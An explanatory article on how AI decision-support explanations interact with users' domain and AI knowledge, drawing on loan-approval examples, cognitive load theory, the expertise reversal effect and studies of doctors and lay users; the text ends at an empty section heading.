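# Tailoring AI explanations to what the user already knows: level of detail, step-by-step delivery and the evidence from human studies

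## AI explanations in decision support and how understanding is measured

Decision support means using a computer system to advise a person who makes a decision and stays responsible for it. For example, a loan officer may see a forecast of whether an applicant will repay, or a radiologist may see an estimate of how likely it is that a scan shows a tumour. Many of these programs are now machine-learning models, which use patterns extracted from past cases instead of hand-written rules. These patterns are often too complex for a person to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the output of such models understandable, mostly by attaching an explanation to the advice.

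People who read these explanations differ in what they already know. A loan officer may be baffled by a chart that a statistician understands immediately, but learn a lot from a remark about local employers that means little to the statistician. Experiments have tested whether people do better when an explanation is tailored to what they already know, both in its level of detail and in whether it is given all at once or in steps. The results are hard to interpret without being careful about what "better" means, because a person can understand an explanation and still distrust the system, or like the explanation and still decide badly.

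In the usual set-up described in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a model predicts an outcome, a person sees the prediction with its explanation, and then the person decides. The paper, a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier experiments, found that explanations added little, on average, to what AI advice achieved by itself.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

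A hypothetical loan applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 elsewhere, has missed one payment and has worked for the same employer for eleven years. The bank's AI system recommends approval for scores of 50 or above. It gives her 35, so it advises refusal. A loan officer sees this advice and makes the final decision.

A feature attribution shows how much each input (a "feature") contributed to the output. It needs a starting point, here the 58 points that a typical applicant gets. This applicant's income takes off 16 points, her debts 9 and the missed payment 5, while her long employment adds 7, so her score is 58 − 16 − 9 − 5 + 7 = 35. The officer would probably see this as a bar chart.

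A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The same figures work for the invented bank, where £15,000 more income raises the applicant's score to exactly 50. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as one that changes the facts as little as possible, but several different changes would usually reverse a decision. The bank's applicant would also reach 50 by clearing her whole debt and earning £3,000 more, which sounds more feasible than a 50% pay rise. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one and suggest offering several counterfactuals, taking into account what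 the person can actually change.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. The officer might see three earlier borrowers with incomes between £28,000 and £33,000 and comparable debts, two of whom stopped repaying. How useful these examples are depends largely on what the system counts as similar, which the officer may have no way of knowing.

No style of explanation is the obvious choice. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people several styles of explanation with stories of refused loans and other unwelcome automated decisions. They studied perceived fairness and concluded that there may be no best approach. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide eight loan requests with different kinds of help. Participants found counterfactuals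 less understandable than the other styles, but made better decisions with them. Feature attributions, the style that most experiments use, did not improve decisions.

### Local, global and faithful explanations

The three explanations above are local: they concern one applicant. A global explanation covers the system's behaviour across all applicants. For the invented bank it fits into a sentence. Start at 11, add a point for every £1,000 of income and every year with the current employer, then subtract a point for every £1,000 of debt and five for every missed payment. (For the applicant that makes 11 + 30 + 11 − 12 − 5, which is 35 again.)

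Real models are seldom this easy to explain. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of experiments up to 2022, lists what designers offer instead: a ranking of features by overall importance, a set of typical examples, facts about the training data, the system's accuracy, or a simple model that imitates the complicated one. The simple model can also take different forms. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gave 340 people either a list of weights, much like the bank's sentence, or a tree of if-then rules. Weights helped most with grading wine, where the effects of the inputs roughly added up, while rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects did not.

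An imitation of an AI system can also misrepresent how that system works. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computes. The attribution for the invented bank is faithful because the score is a sum. Suppose instead that the system relied on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation attributed the score to her income because low incomes and certain postcodes go together. The explanation would seem sensible to the officer but be false. Even a faithful explanation can accompany bad advice, because it accurately describes the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is good.

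In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how less faithful explanations affect people's ability to predict an AI's decisions. They showed 200 people a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes, with a coloured overlay marking the part of each curve that had supposedly determined its class. Depending on the group, the overlay covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that was actually decisive. Participants predicted the AI's choice correctly 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% of the time on average, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

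The effect of reducing faithfulness from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. There was no meaningful further loss between 70% and 55%, where most participants were already close to guessing. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, many participants stayed near chance. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject, so the study leaves open whether expertise would make up for an unfaithful explanation or make its effects worse.

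### Intelligible to whom

In the European Union, the recipient's understanding is also a legal matter. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing.

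In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that the person can respond to the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, although an expert for the Vienna court had listed the formula as a minimum disclosure. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. That is close to the counterfactual of Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 denied that the regulation contained a binding right to explanation. The applicant's right does not extend to a loan officer who takes advice from a system.

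Two kinds of prior knowledge affect whether a reader understands an explanation. The first is domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject of the decision. A loan officer with twenty years' experience knows when a missed payment is a warning and when it is a bank's clerical error, and she can judge whether £12,000 of debt is alarming on the applicant's income. But if she has never heard of a baseline, she might take "−16" to mean that the applicant is 16% more likely to default.

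AI knowledge is knowledge of how AI systems work. A data analyst with plenty of it who joined the bank last month knows that the −16 compares this applicant with a typical one, that it describes the model and not the causes of default, and that the chart may misrepresent the model. But he cannot tell whether the debt is alarming, so he would accept foolish advice that the officer could catch. He could, however, catch a misreading of the chart that she would act on.

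Experiments have rarely recruited either of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used novices.

### Testing comprehension

Comprehension here means understanding that a test can show. The most common test is forward simulation, in which people predict what the AI will output for a new case. For example, a participant who has studied the invented bank's system might see an applicant with an income of £38,000, no debts, no missed payments and two years in her job. If they understand the weights, they will predict a narrow approval, since her score is 51. Participants are marked on whether they predict the AI's output, even when that output is wrong, so someone who foresees that the system will reject a good borrower is marked correct. Forward simulation therefore tests understanding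 of the system rather than whether the participant would lend wisely.

In counterfactual simulation, people must change one input so that the output flips. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that this was harder for people than forward simulation, presumably because they must reason backwards from the result. In quizzes, people answer questions about the explanation or the system, such as which factor counted most against this applicant, or whether clearing her debt would have been enough (it would not, since it brings her to 47). In recall tests, researchers remove the explanation before testing people. This can change the ranking of explanations. In the same experiment, people found if-then rules harder to use from memory than on the screen, and their predictions became less accurate, but there was no such drop with weights.

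These tests can give different results, so a study that reports only one test of comprehension has measured only one ability. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people in the group with fully faithful explanations predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs correctly, but only 12 of them could name the pattern that the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. These 11 people may have learned to predict the outputs without learning the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, as abstract curves are awkward to describe.

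Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the system works". This takes little time or money, but the ratings often don't match test scores.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of taking the advice. The two are easy to confuse because trust is one cause of reliance. Ma names others, including time pressure, workload, perceived risk and self-confidence. An officer with many files left and little time may well follow a system she distrusts.

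To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a loan-approval experiment, uses the usual method. Each participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's prediction and an explanation, and may change the answer. The table applies this procedure to ten invented loans. "Right" means that the choice to approve or refuse matches the borrower's later repayment record.

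| Loan | Person alone | AI advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | agreement |
| 2 | right | right | right | agreement |
| 3 | right | right | right | agreement |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | person switched to good advice |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | person switched to good advice |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | person resisted bad advice |
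| 8 | right | wrong | right | person resisted bad advice |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance on the broad count only |

Underreliance is rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. The AI gave good advice on six loans, and the person rejected it once, on loan 6. Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. The AI gave bad advice on four loans, and the person followed it on two of them, loans 9 and 10.

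Loan 10 is open to dispute because the person had already made the same mistake alone, so the advice may have changed nothing. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns against inferring reliance when the first decision and the advice agree. On this stricter view only disagreements count, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives formulas for the two resulting proportions. When the first decision is wrong and the advice is good, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches, here two of three (loans 4 and 5, out of 4 to 6). When the first decision is right and the advice is bad, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the first decision, also two of three (loans 7 and 8, out of 7 to 9).

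So the same behaviour yields an overreliance rate of 50% on the broad count and 33% on the strict one. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the broad count, ten that used the strict one, and two that used a third scheme.

How often people follow the AI is by itself a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. The final decision matches the advice on seven of the ten loans, but following this AI seven times could have led to anything from three right decisions to nine, depending on which seven. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time. People who follow it in two thirds of cases may reach 100% accuracy or 33.3%.

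### Better than either alone

The remaining measure is the accuracy of the final decision, which is what a bank or a hospital cares about for most purposes. The person and the AI each got six loans right alone, and together they got seven. This is called complementary performance, which means that a person with AI does better than either does alone.

The extra correct decision can only come from loans where the person and the AI disagreed, because the final decision always kept any answer they shared. Compared with the AI alone, the person's input corrected the decisions on loans 7 and 8 but made the one on loan 6 wrong, a net gain of one. Compared with the person alone, the AI's advice corrected the decisions on loans 4 and 5 but made the one on loan 9 wrong, also a net gain of one. Both net gains must be positive for the person and AI together to outperform each alone. Campagner, Cabitza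 and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this result synergy and derive general conditions for it from how far each side corrects the other's errors.

They then looked at seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap". When the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, they can stop correcting it, and the two together can then no longer beat the AI alone. This sets a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation that only persuades people to accept more advice will raise their accuracy if the AI is good, but never above the AI's own accuracy.

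*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a formal definition that treats complementary performance as a yes-or-no property. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also reports the team's margin over the better of the human or the AI working alone, which is more informative. Here the margin is one loan in ten, which could easily be due to luck.

Reviewers compare results from different tests and scales using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the group with the most faithful explanations averaged 0.690 correct and the group with the least faithful explanations averaged 0.525. Dividing that gap by a standard deviation of about 0.19 gives a standardised mean difference of 0.865.

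## Why prior knowledge changes what an explanation does

The main theory of how prior knowledge changes the effect of an explanation is cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching. It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about.

### Working memory, schemas and cognitive load

Working memory can hold only a few new items at once, and only briefly, while long-term memory has no practical limit. People organise knowledge in long-term memory into schemas, each of which combines many details but takes up only one place in working memory. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, an article for teachers, gives the example of 25 × 25 × 4, which is easier for someone who already knows what 25 × 4 is.

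The experienced loan officer at the invented bank has a schema for steady earners who have borrowed a little too much, so she can take in the applicant's income, debts, missed payment and long employment as one familiar type. The newly hired data analyst has to hold four separate facts in mind and work out how they relate. But the analyst can read the bar chart at a glance, while the loan officer has to keep track of a baseline, four bars and their signs.

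Cognitive load is the demand a task or text makes on working memory. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) distinguishes three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and rises with the number of elements a person must connect to understand it. Extraneous load comes from effort that contributes nothing to understanding, such as searching a report for the key to a chart. Germane load comes from extra effort that deepens learning, such as explaining each step of a solution to oneself. Kalyuga acknowledges that intrinsic and germane load are hard to separate, and the Chartered College article follows a later version of the theory that omits germane load.

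Suppose the bank adds a paragraph to the chart explaining that missed payments often come before a default, that £12,000 is a lot to owe on an income of £30,000, and that long employment makes an income more secure. The analyst lacks a schema that would supply these connections, so without the paragraph he would have to guess at them and test his guesses, which takes up working memory and teaches him little.

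As she reads, the officer recalls her own view of missed payments, compares it with the text and works out whether any differences matter. According to Kalyuga, this comparison is extraneous load for an expert because it uses working memory without adding knowledge. The Chartered College of Teaching describes a study by Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler that found the same burden in expert readers of Shakespeare. Novices learned more when the extracts came with a line-by-line modern translation and notes, while experts did better with the text alone. Experts who got the notes reported a higher load because they could not help checking them against their own interpretations.

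### The expertise reversal effect

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller looked for it by training the same novices over several weeks as they became more expert. In one experiment, trainees studied electrical wiring from either diagrams with embedded explanatory text or the diagrams alone. At first the text helped a great deal. After intensive training, the trainees who had only the diagrams scored higher and rated the material as easier.

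The table gives results from this series as Kalyuga reports them. The figures are standardised mean differences, and a positive number means the fuller guidance worked better. A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step.

| Fuller guidance and its alternative | Novices | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text in wiring diagram, or diagram alone (operation and troubleshooting test) | 1.67 | −0.44 |
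| Text in wiring diagram, or diagram alone (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Narrated explanation of animated diagram, or diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples, or solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples, or exploring alone | 0.69 | −0.33 |

In the fourth row the advantage shrinks but does not reverse, as also happens in other studies. The name of the effect can mislead in two further ways. Expertise reverses which version works better, but experts usually still do better than novices with either one. And an "expert" here is someone with a few weeks' practice at a narrow task, which is far less experience than a loan officer has after twenty years.

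A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain, a company that runs conferences for teachers, reports the results in its article *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Strong support beat weak support by 0.505 standard deviations for learners with low prior knowledge, but was worse than weak support by 0.428 for learners with high prior knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with strong support did better than about 69% of novices with weak support, while the average knowledgeable learner with strong support did worse than about 67% of those with weak support. The benefit to novices is substantial, though much smaller than in the early experiments. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

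There is good evidence that support should vary with prior knowledge, but weaker evidence that cognitive load is the reason. Learning and the Brain also mentions motivation, since knowledgeable students may resent close guidance. Kalyuga discusses an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which extra explanations in a science text helped readers with little background, while readers who knew more did better on harder questions with the sparser text. McNamara and colleagues thought the gaps in the sparser text made knowledgeable readers think harder, which is a different explanation from overload.

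Whether the reversal appears also depends on what the test measures. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical data analysis with or without explanations. The researchers made some of them "experts" by giving them a better introductory text. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

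The people who know least don't always gain the most from an explanation. *Learning From Multiple Representations* describes a refinement of the theory in which people with a medium level of knowledge gain most, because beginners may not know enough to use the help. For example, highlighting the word "baseline" doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what a baseline is. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* similarly found that training in how to combine text and pictures improved recall only for learners who already knew enough about the subject, and was useless or even harmful for the rest.

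Support that helps novices can also help more knowledgeable learners when the material is difficult. In an experiment that Kalyuga reviews, Lee and colleagues added pictures, such as burners, to a chemistry simulation about gases. When two quantities varied, the pictures helped pupils with little knowledge of science and hindered those with more, but they helped both groups when three quantities varied at once.

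### From classrooms to brief decisions

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* that reading an AI explanation is a form of learning, and that theories of learning should guide the design of explanations. They also point out that people often ignore AI explanations, and that time and incentives affect whether anyone learns from them. A loan officer with a few minutes for each file is therefore only partly like a student, and she may skip a paragraph she finds redundant. Skipping it would spare her most of the burden, since Kalyuga expects redundant material to harm experts mainly when they cannot avoid it.

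Teaching experiments also measure what people can do later, usually when they can no longer see the explanation. The officer needs to make one correct decision now, with the explanation on her screen, and does not need to remember it afterwards.

A worked example in a textbook is correct, whereas AI advice may be wrong, and this is the most important difference between them. Checking an explanation against her own knowledge wastes an expert's effort in a classroom, but at the bank it is how she would catch a mistake in the AI's advice. Higher cognitive load might therefore go with better decisions there.

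Experiments with AI explanations do not consistently show the classroom pattern, in which novices gain more from explanations than experts do. Ma concluded from the studies up to 2022 that experts usually gain more. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that explanations could improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices.

Few studies have directly tested the load theory in work with AI. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) measured the load on professionals using AI at work. Higher extraneous load was associated with lower-quality output, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that experience protects people against high intrinsic load, because experts have schemas that compress it, but the study found no sign of this. The findings are correlational, so they do not show that load reduced quality.

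*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared human-AI teams with and without explanations. The 14 teams without explanations averaged 125 points and the 24 teams with them averaged 114, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Cognitive load did not differ significantly between the groups, so if the explanations did lower scores, overload was probably not the reason.

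The officer's working memory is limited, just as a student's is, so it is reasonable to expect an unfamiliar chart to strain it. But the classroom results do not show that she will decide better with less explanation.

### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation by a subtraction:

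E_ex = C_ex − C

C is a group's average accuracy on new cases after its members have tried to learn a concept from examples unaided. C_ex is the group's average accuracy after briefly studying an explanation of the rules that a machine-learning program has extracted from the examples. The effect of the explanation, E_ex, is C_ex minus C. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if it is negative.

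The definition includes the group, so the same explanation can be beneficial to some people and harmful to others. For example, an explanation might raise trainees' accuracy by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70%, but lower experienced officers' accuracy by 5 points, from 90% to 85%.

Ai and colleagues then conjecture that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One concerns how hard the rules are to learn. Suppose that the rules use p basic concepts and follow m templates, each with at most j conditions, and that everyone in the group can grasp at most n rules. The bound is

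B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

B is the number of possible rule sets that a learner can search through. The conjecture is that an explanation does harm (E_ex < 0) if the rules it explains come from a space larger than B.

The other bound concerns how hard the rules are to apply. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols that a person has to keep track of at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board itself, and finding a single legal move has a total of 34. If the total for the explained rules is no lower than the total for solving the problem from the bare minimum of concepts, the explanation should bring no benefit (E_ex ≤ 0).

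To test this, the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but players are unlikely to recognise it. Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on nine positions where they learned which of two moves was right, and then answered 15 more questions. During practice, half of them also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The main comparison had 29 people in each group, all with middling scores at the start.

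The effect of the explanations depended on the difficulty of the position. In positions where the player could win in one move, they made no difference. The rule for those positions amounts to "make the winning move", and following it takes no less effort than looking for that move without the rule. In positions winnable in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). They had learned to make a move that gave them two pairs and left their opponent with none, which saved them from having to imagine the opponent's replies. (A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty.) In positions winnable in three moves, accuracy fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

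The bound on learning accounts for the fall. In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Ai and colleagues judged from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that this group could grasp two rules, which gives 32² = 1,024 possibilities. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion.

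The fit is less impressive because the limit of two rules came from participants in the same experiment. A stronger test would measure the limit in one group and use it to predict harm in another. The experiment also does not show where between two and seven rules the harm begins.

Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already played too well to improve and that the schoolchildren were overwhelmed. This interpretation would fit the idea that prior knowledge determines what an explanation does, but they offered it after seeing the results. They propose teaching complex rules in smaller parts, starting with the simple ones.

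### Why spotting errors takes knowledge of the task

The rules explained in the Island Game were always correct. A loan officer also has to notice when the system is wrong, and Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation alone cannot help her do that.

They distinguish three things that a person might understand. In the loan example, these are the truth, f (whether an applicant with these characteristics will repay), the model, g (whether the system recommends approval), and the model's error, z (whether the recommendation and the truth differ). A person has beliefs about all three, as well as intuitions about the task, such as the belief that older borrowers are more reliable. These intuitions are a form of domain knowledge, though they can be false.

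The argument starts from the fact that the usual explanations come from the model alone. A feature attribution describes how g treats an applicant and contains no separate information about whether she will repay. Chen and colleagues also assume that the recommendation is already the best that the model can make, so that the explanation holds nothing the model could have used to correct itself. Two theorems follow:

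- If people cannot see the model's output, an explanation can help them predict it.
- If they can see the output, an explanation cannot improve their understanding of the truth or of the model's errors beyond what the output already gives them, unless they bring intuitions about the task.

It follows that, without such intuitions, complementary performance is impossible on any task where people do not already know the answers. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic but knows no human language. A system highlights the word "basketball" and assigns an article to sport. The alien can learn that the system links this string of symbols to that category, but cannot tell whether the system is right. The people who judged abstract curves in the experiment by Baer and colleagues were in much the same position. They could learn to predict the AI, as the theory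 allows, but lacked the outside knowledge to criticise it.

Without relevant prior knowledge, the bank analyst can follow the arithmetic but has no reason to think any of the deductions are mistaken, so he can only accept the refusal.

The officer can do more with the chart because it can activate two kinds of intuition that Chen and colleagues describe. Intuitions about relevance concern whether the model should use a certain input at all. If the chart showed a deduction for the applicant's postcode, the officer might object that the postcode is irrelevant to this woman's case. Intuitions about mechanism concern whether an input should push the result in that direction or by that much. Suppose the officer has learned that one missed payment and moderate debts mean little when someone has spent eleven years in the same job. The chart shows her that the refusal depends partly on these two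 factors. Without them, the score would be 11 + 30 + 11 = 52, enough for approval.

The officer could still get this wrong by misreading the chart. If she just adds back the two bars, she gets 35 + 9 + 5 = 49 and lets the refusal stand. The bar for debt compares the applicant with a typical one, who owes £3,000, so it shows only 9 of the 12 points deducted for the applicant's debts. In this case the officer needs to know something about AI as well as lending. And if her belief about long-serving employees is false, the explanation will have helped her overrule good advice.

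An explanation can also give people new intuitions. In one dataset of hotel reviews, a model used the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. This makes sense once one knows that the fakes were all about Chicago hotels and that people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. Designers can also add information from outside the model, such as how often its advice has been right in similar cases. The theorems do not rule out a benefit from this, because the explanation no longer comes from the model alone.

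The claim about errors may be slightly too strong, because a chart also shows whether an applicant scored 49 or 10, and advice is usually less reliable close to the pass mark. Even the analyst could use the score to decide which files to show a colleague, although refusal would still be his best guess for an applicant who scored 49.

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. For some participants, the labels read only "feature A" and "feature B", so they couldn't use most of their intuitions. These participants agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real labels.

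Another comparison involved 70 people who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. When the AI's prediction matched their expectations, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age. When the prediction went against their expectations, they agreed 25% of the time or less. Whether the prediction matched their expectations therefore affected agreement far more than which feature the explanation highlighted. The experiment shows that intuitions affect reliance, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the theorems, because the AI's predictions were invented and the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy.

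### When explanation fails despite good will

The officer could in principle gain the AI knowledge she lacks if someone explained the chart to her. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that such an explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly.

Truong and colleagues treat the explainer's and the listener's knowledge as networks of concepts. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener also knows and build a path from it to the new one, but the explainer does not know which concepts they share. In their example, an engineer has to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. Comparing the model to asking for second opinions might work at once, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

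In the model, the explainer tries one concept at a time. Most of the assumptions make success easier than it would be in reality. Every concept in the explainer's network connects to every other, the explainer can put all of them into words, and the listener accepts a path of any length from a shared concept. Both sides benefit equally from success, and the only obstacle is that each attempt takes effort.

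If the explainer has N_R concepts and shares N_K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is N_R / (N_K + 1). For an explainer with 300 concepts, that is about 27 attempts if 10 are shared, about 14 if 20 are shared, and 150 if only one is shared. For the same overlap, a more knowledgeable explainer needs more attempts because it has more wrong places to start.

Whoever controls the conversation stops when the expected benefit of the next attempt falls below its cost. If 10 of 300 concepts are shared, the first attempt has about a 3% chance of success, so it is not worth making if it costs more than about 3% of what success would bring. Failures are also discouraging. Someone with no idea how much the two sides share should give the first attempt a 50% chance, but after one failure only about a third. It can therefore be rational to give up while a shared concept is still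 waiting to be found. (The rule looks only one step ahead, so someone who expected their chances to improve might be right to go on for longer.)

Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because they cannot get an explanation in time. They consider this worse than having an explanation, because a person who merely accepts a result cannot adapt it or apply it elsewhere. They also warn that language models can produce plausible but false explanations, which would gain undeserved trust.

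The word "inevitable" in the title depends on the assumption that the explainer searches blindly. Real listeners can say what they know, and a colleague who had watched the officer work for a week would probably skip the baselines and start by asking how this applicant compares with the bank's usual customers.

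## What people with different backgrounds take from the same explanation

Studies that give the same explanation to people with different levels of knowledge have so far found the largest differences between doctors and the general public. Age, gender and personality have explained much less. Some of the disagreement about personalised explanations comes from treating the effects of knowledge and the effects of these other traits as one question.

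### What novices and experts ask for

Older advisory programs, called knowledge-based systems, applied rules that specialists had written by hand. Users could choose to see the rules behind a recommendation. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The Use of Explanations in Knowledge-Based Systems*, found that users' knowledge of the subject affected which explanations they asked for and why.

Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The Differential Use and Effect of Knowledge-Based System Explanations in Novice and Expert Judgment Decisions*, gave a working system to insolvency professionals, ranging from junior staff to managers and partners. While users entered data, the system offered general explanations of how the pieces of information were related. After making its recommendation, it offered explanations of the result. Junior staff used the general explanations more than senior staff, who mostly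 wanted the result explained. At the invented bank, the new analyst would ask why debt matters, and the experienced officer would ask why this applicant got only 35 points.

People do not always prefer the explanation they understand best. *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared visual and written explanations of a model's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual ones but understood them significantly less well. Combining pictures with text improved their understanding. These users would often have picked the version they understood less well if a system had let them choose between the visual and written ones.

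*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared tasks instead of readers with different backgrounds. People predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend, which most people have some ideas about, or what type of forest covered a piece of land, which is less familiar. On the forest task, many types of explanation had none of the benefits Wang and Yin were looking for. Feature attributions did better on the reoffending task. This fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that people need intuitions about a task to benefit much from an explanation. But the two tasks differ in other ways, so familiarity may not fully explain the results.

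### Doctors and the public

Even among doctors, the benefit of an explanation can depend on their specialty. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023), physicians reviewed eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Some also saw marks on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. The doctors who benefited were those who did not specialise in the task; a specialist who would have spotted the abnormality anyway has less to gain.

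All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a doctor who copied it without looking at the X-rays would have got every case right. The marks may have helped doctors check the advice or only persuaded them to accept it. Telling these apart requires an experiment that includes some wrong advice.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared formats for AI explanations with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin diseases with help from an AI system. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) lists the formats as a prediction with a confidence score, similar images, heat maps that highlight parts of the image, and text from a language model.

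The text affected lay people most. It raised their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing rationale accompanied bad advice.

Whether lay people gain overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same baseline, lay people break even when the AI is right in 21 ÷ (13 + 21), or about 62%, of cases. With a less accurate AI, the fluent text would do them more harm than good. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in this experiment, AI help as a whole generally improved the accuracy of both groups.

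Physicians know more medicine than the public, and they are also used to making diagnoses and being responsible for them. Any of these differences could make them harder to mislead. Medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did, so some medical education was not enough to make them as hard to mislead. In the Columbia DBMI article, Xu suggests that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

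The explanations harmed novices, and only when the AI was wrong. They did not hinder experts, so this pattern differs from the expertise reversal effect.

Experience only partly protected the physicians from deferring to the AI. They deferred more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and they deferred particularly strongly to the language model's text. How critical a doctor is can therefore depend on when the explanation arrives, even if the doctor's knowledge stays the same.

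Knowing about AI may be less of a safeguard than knowing about medicine. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. Both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons, and both found unintended uses for the explanations. At the bank, the analyst might trust a deduction of 16 points because he knows an exact calculation produced it, while the officer might trust it because it looks precise, but neither is a reason to think the applicant will default.

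### What doctors, patients and AI specialists want to know

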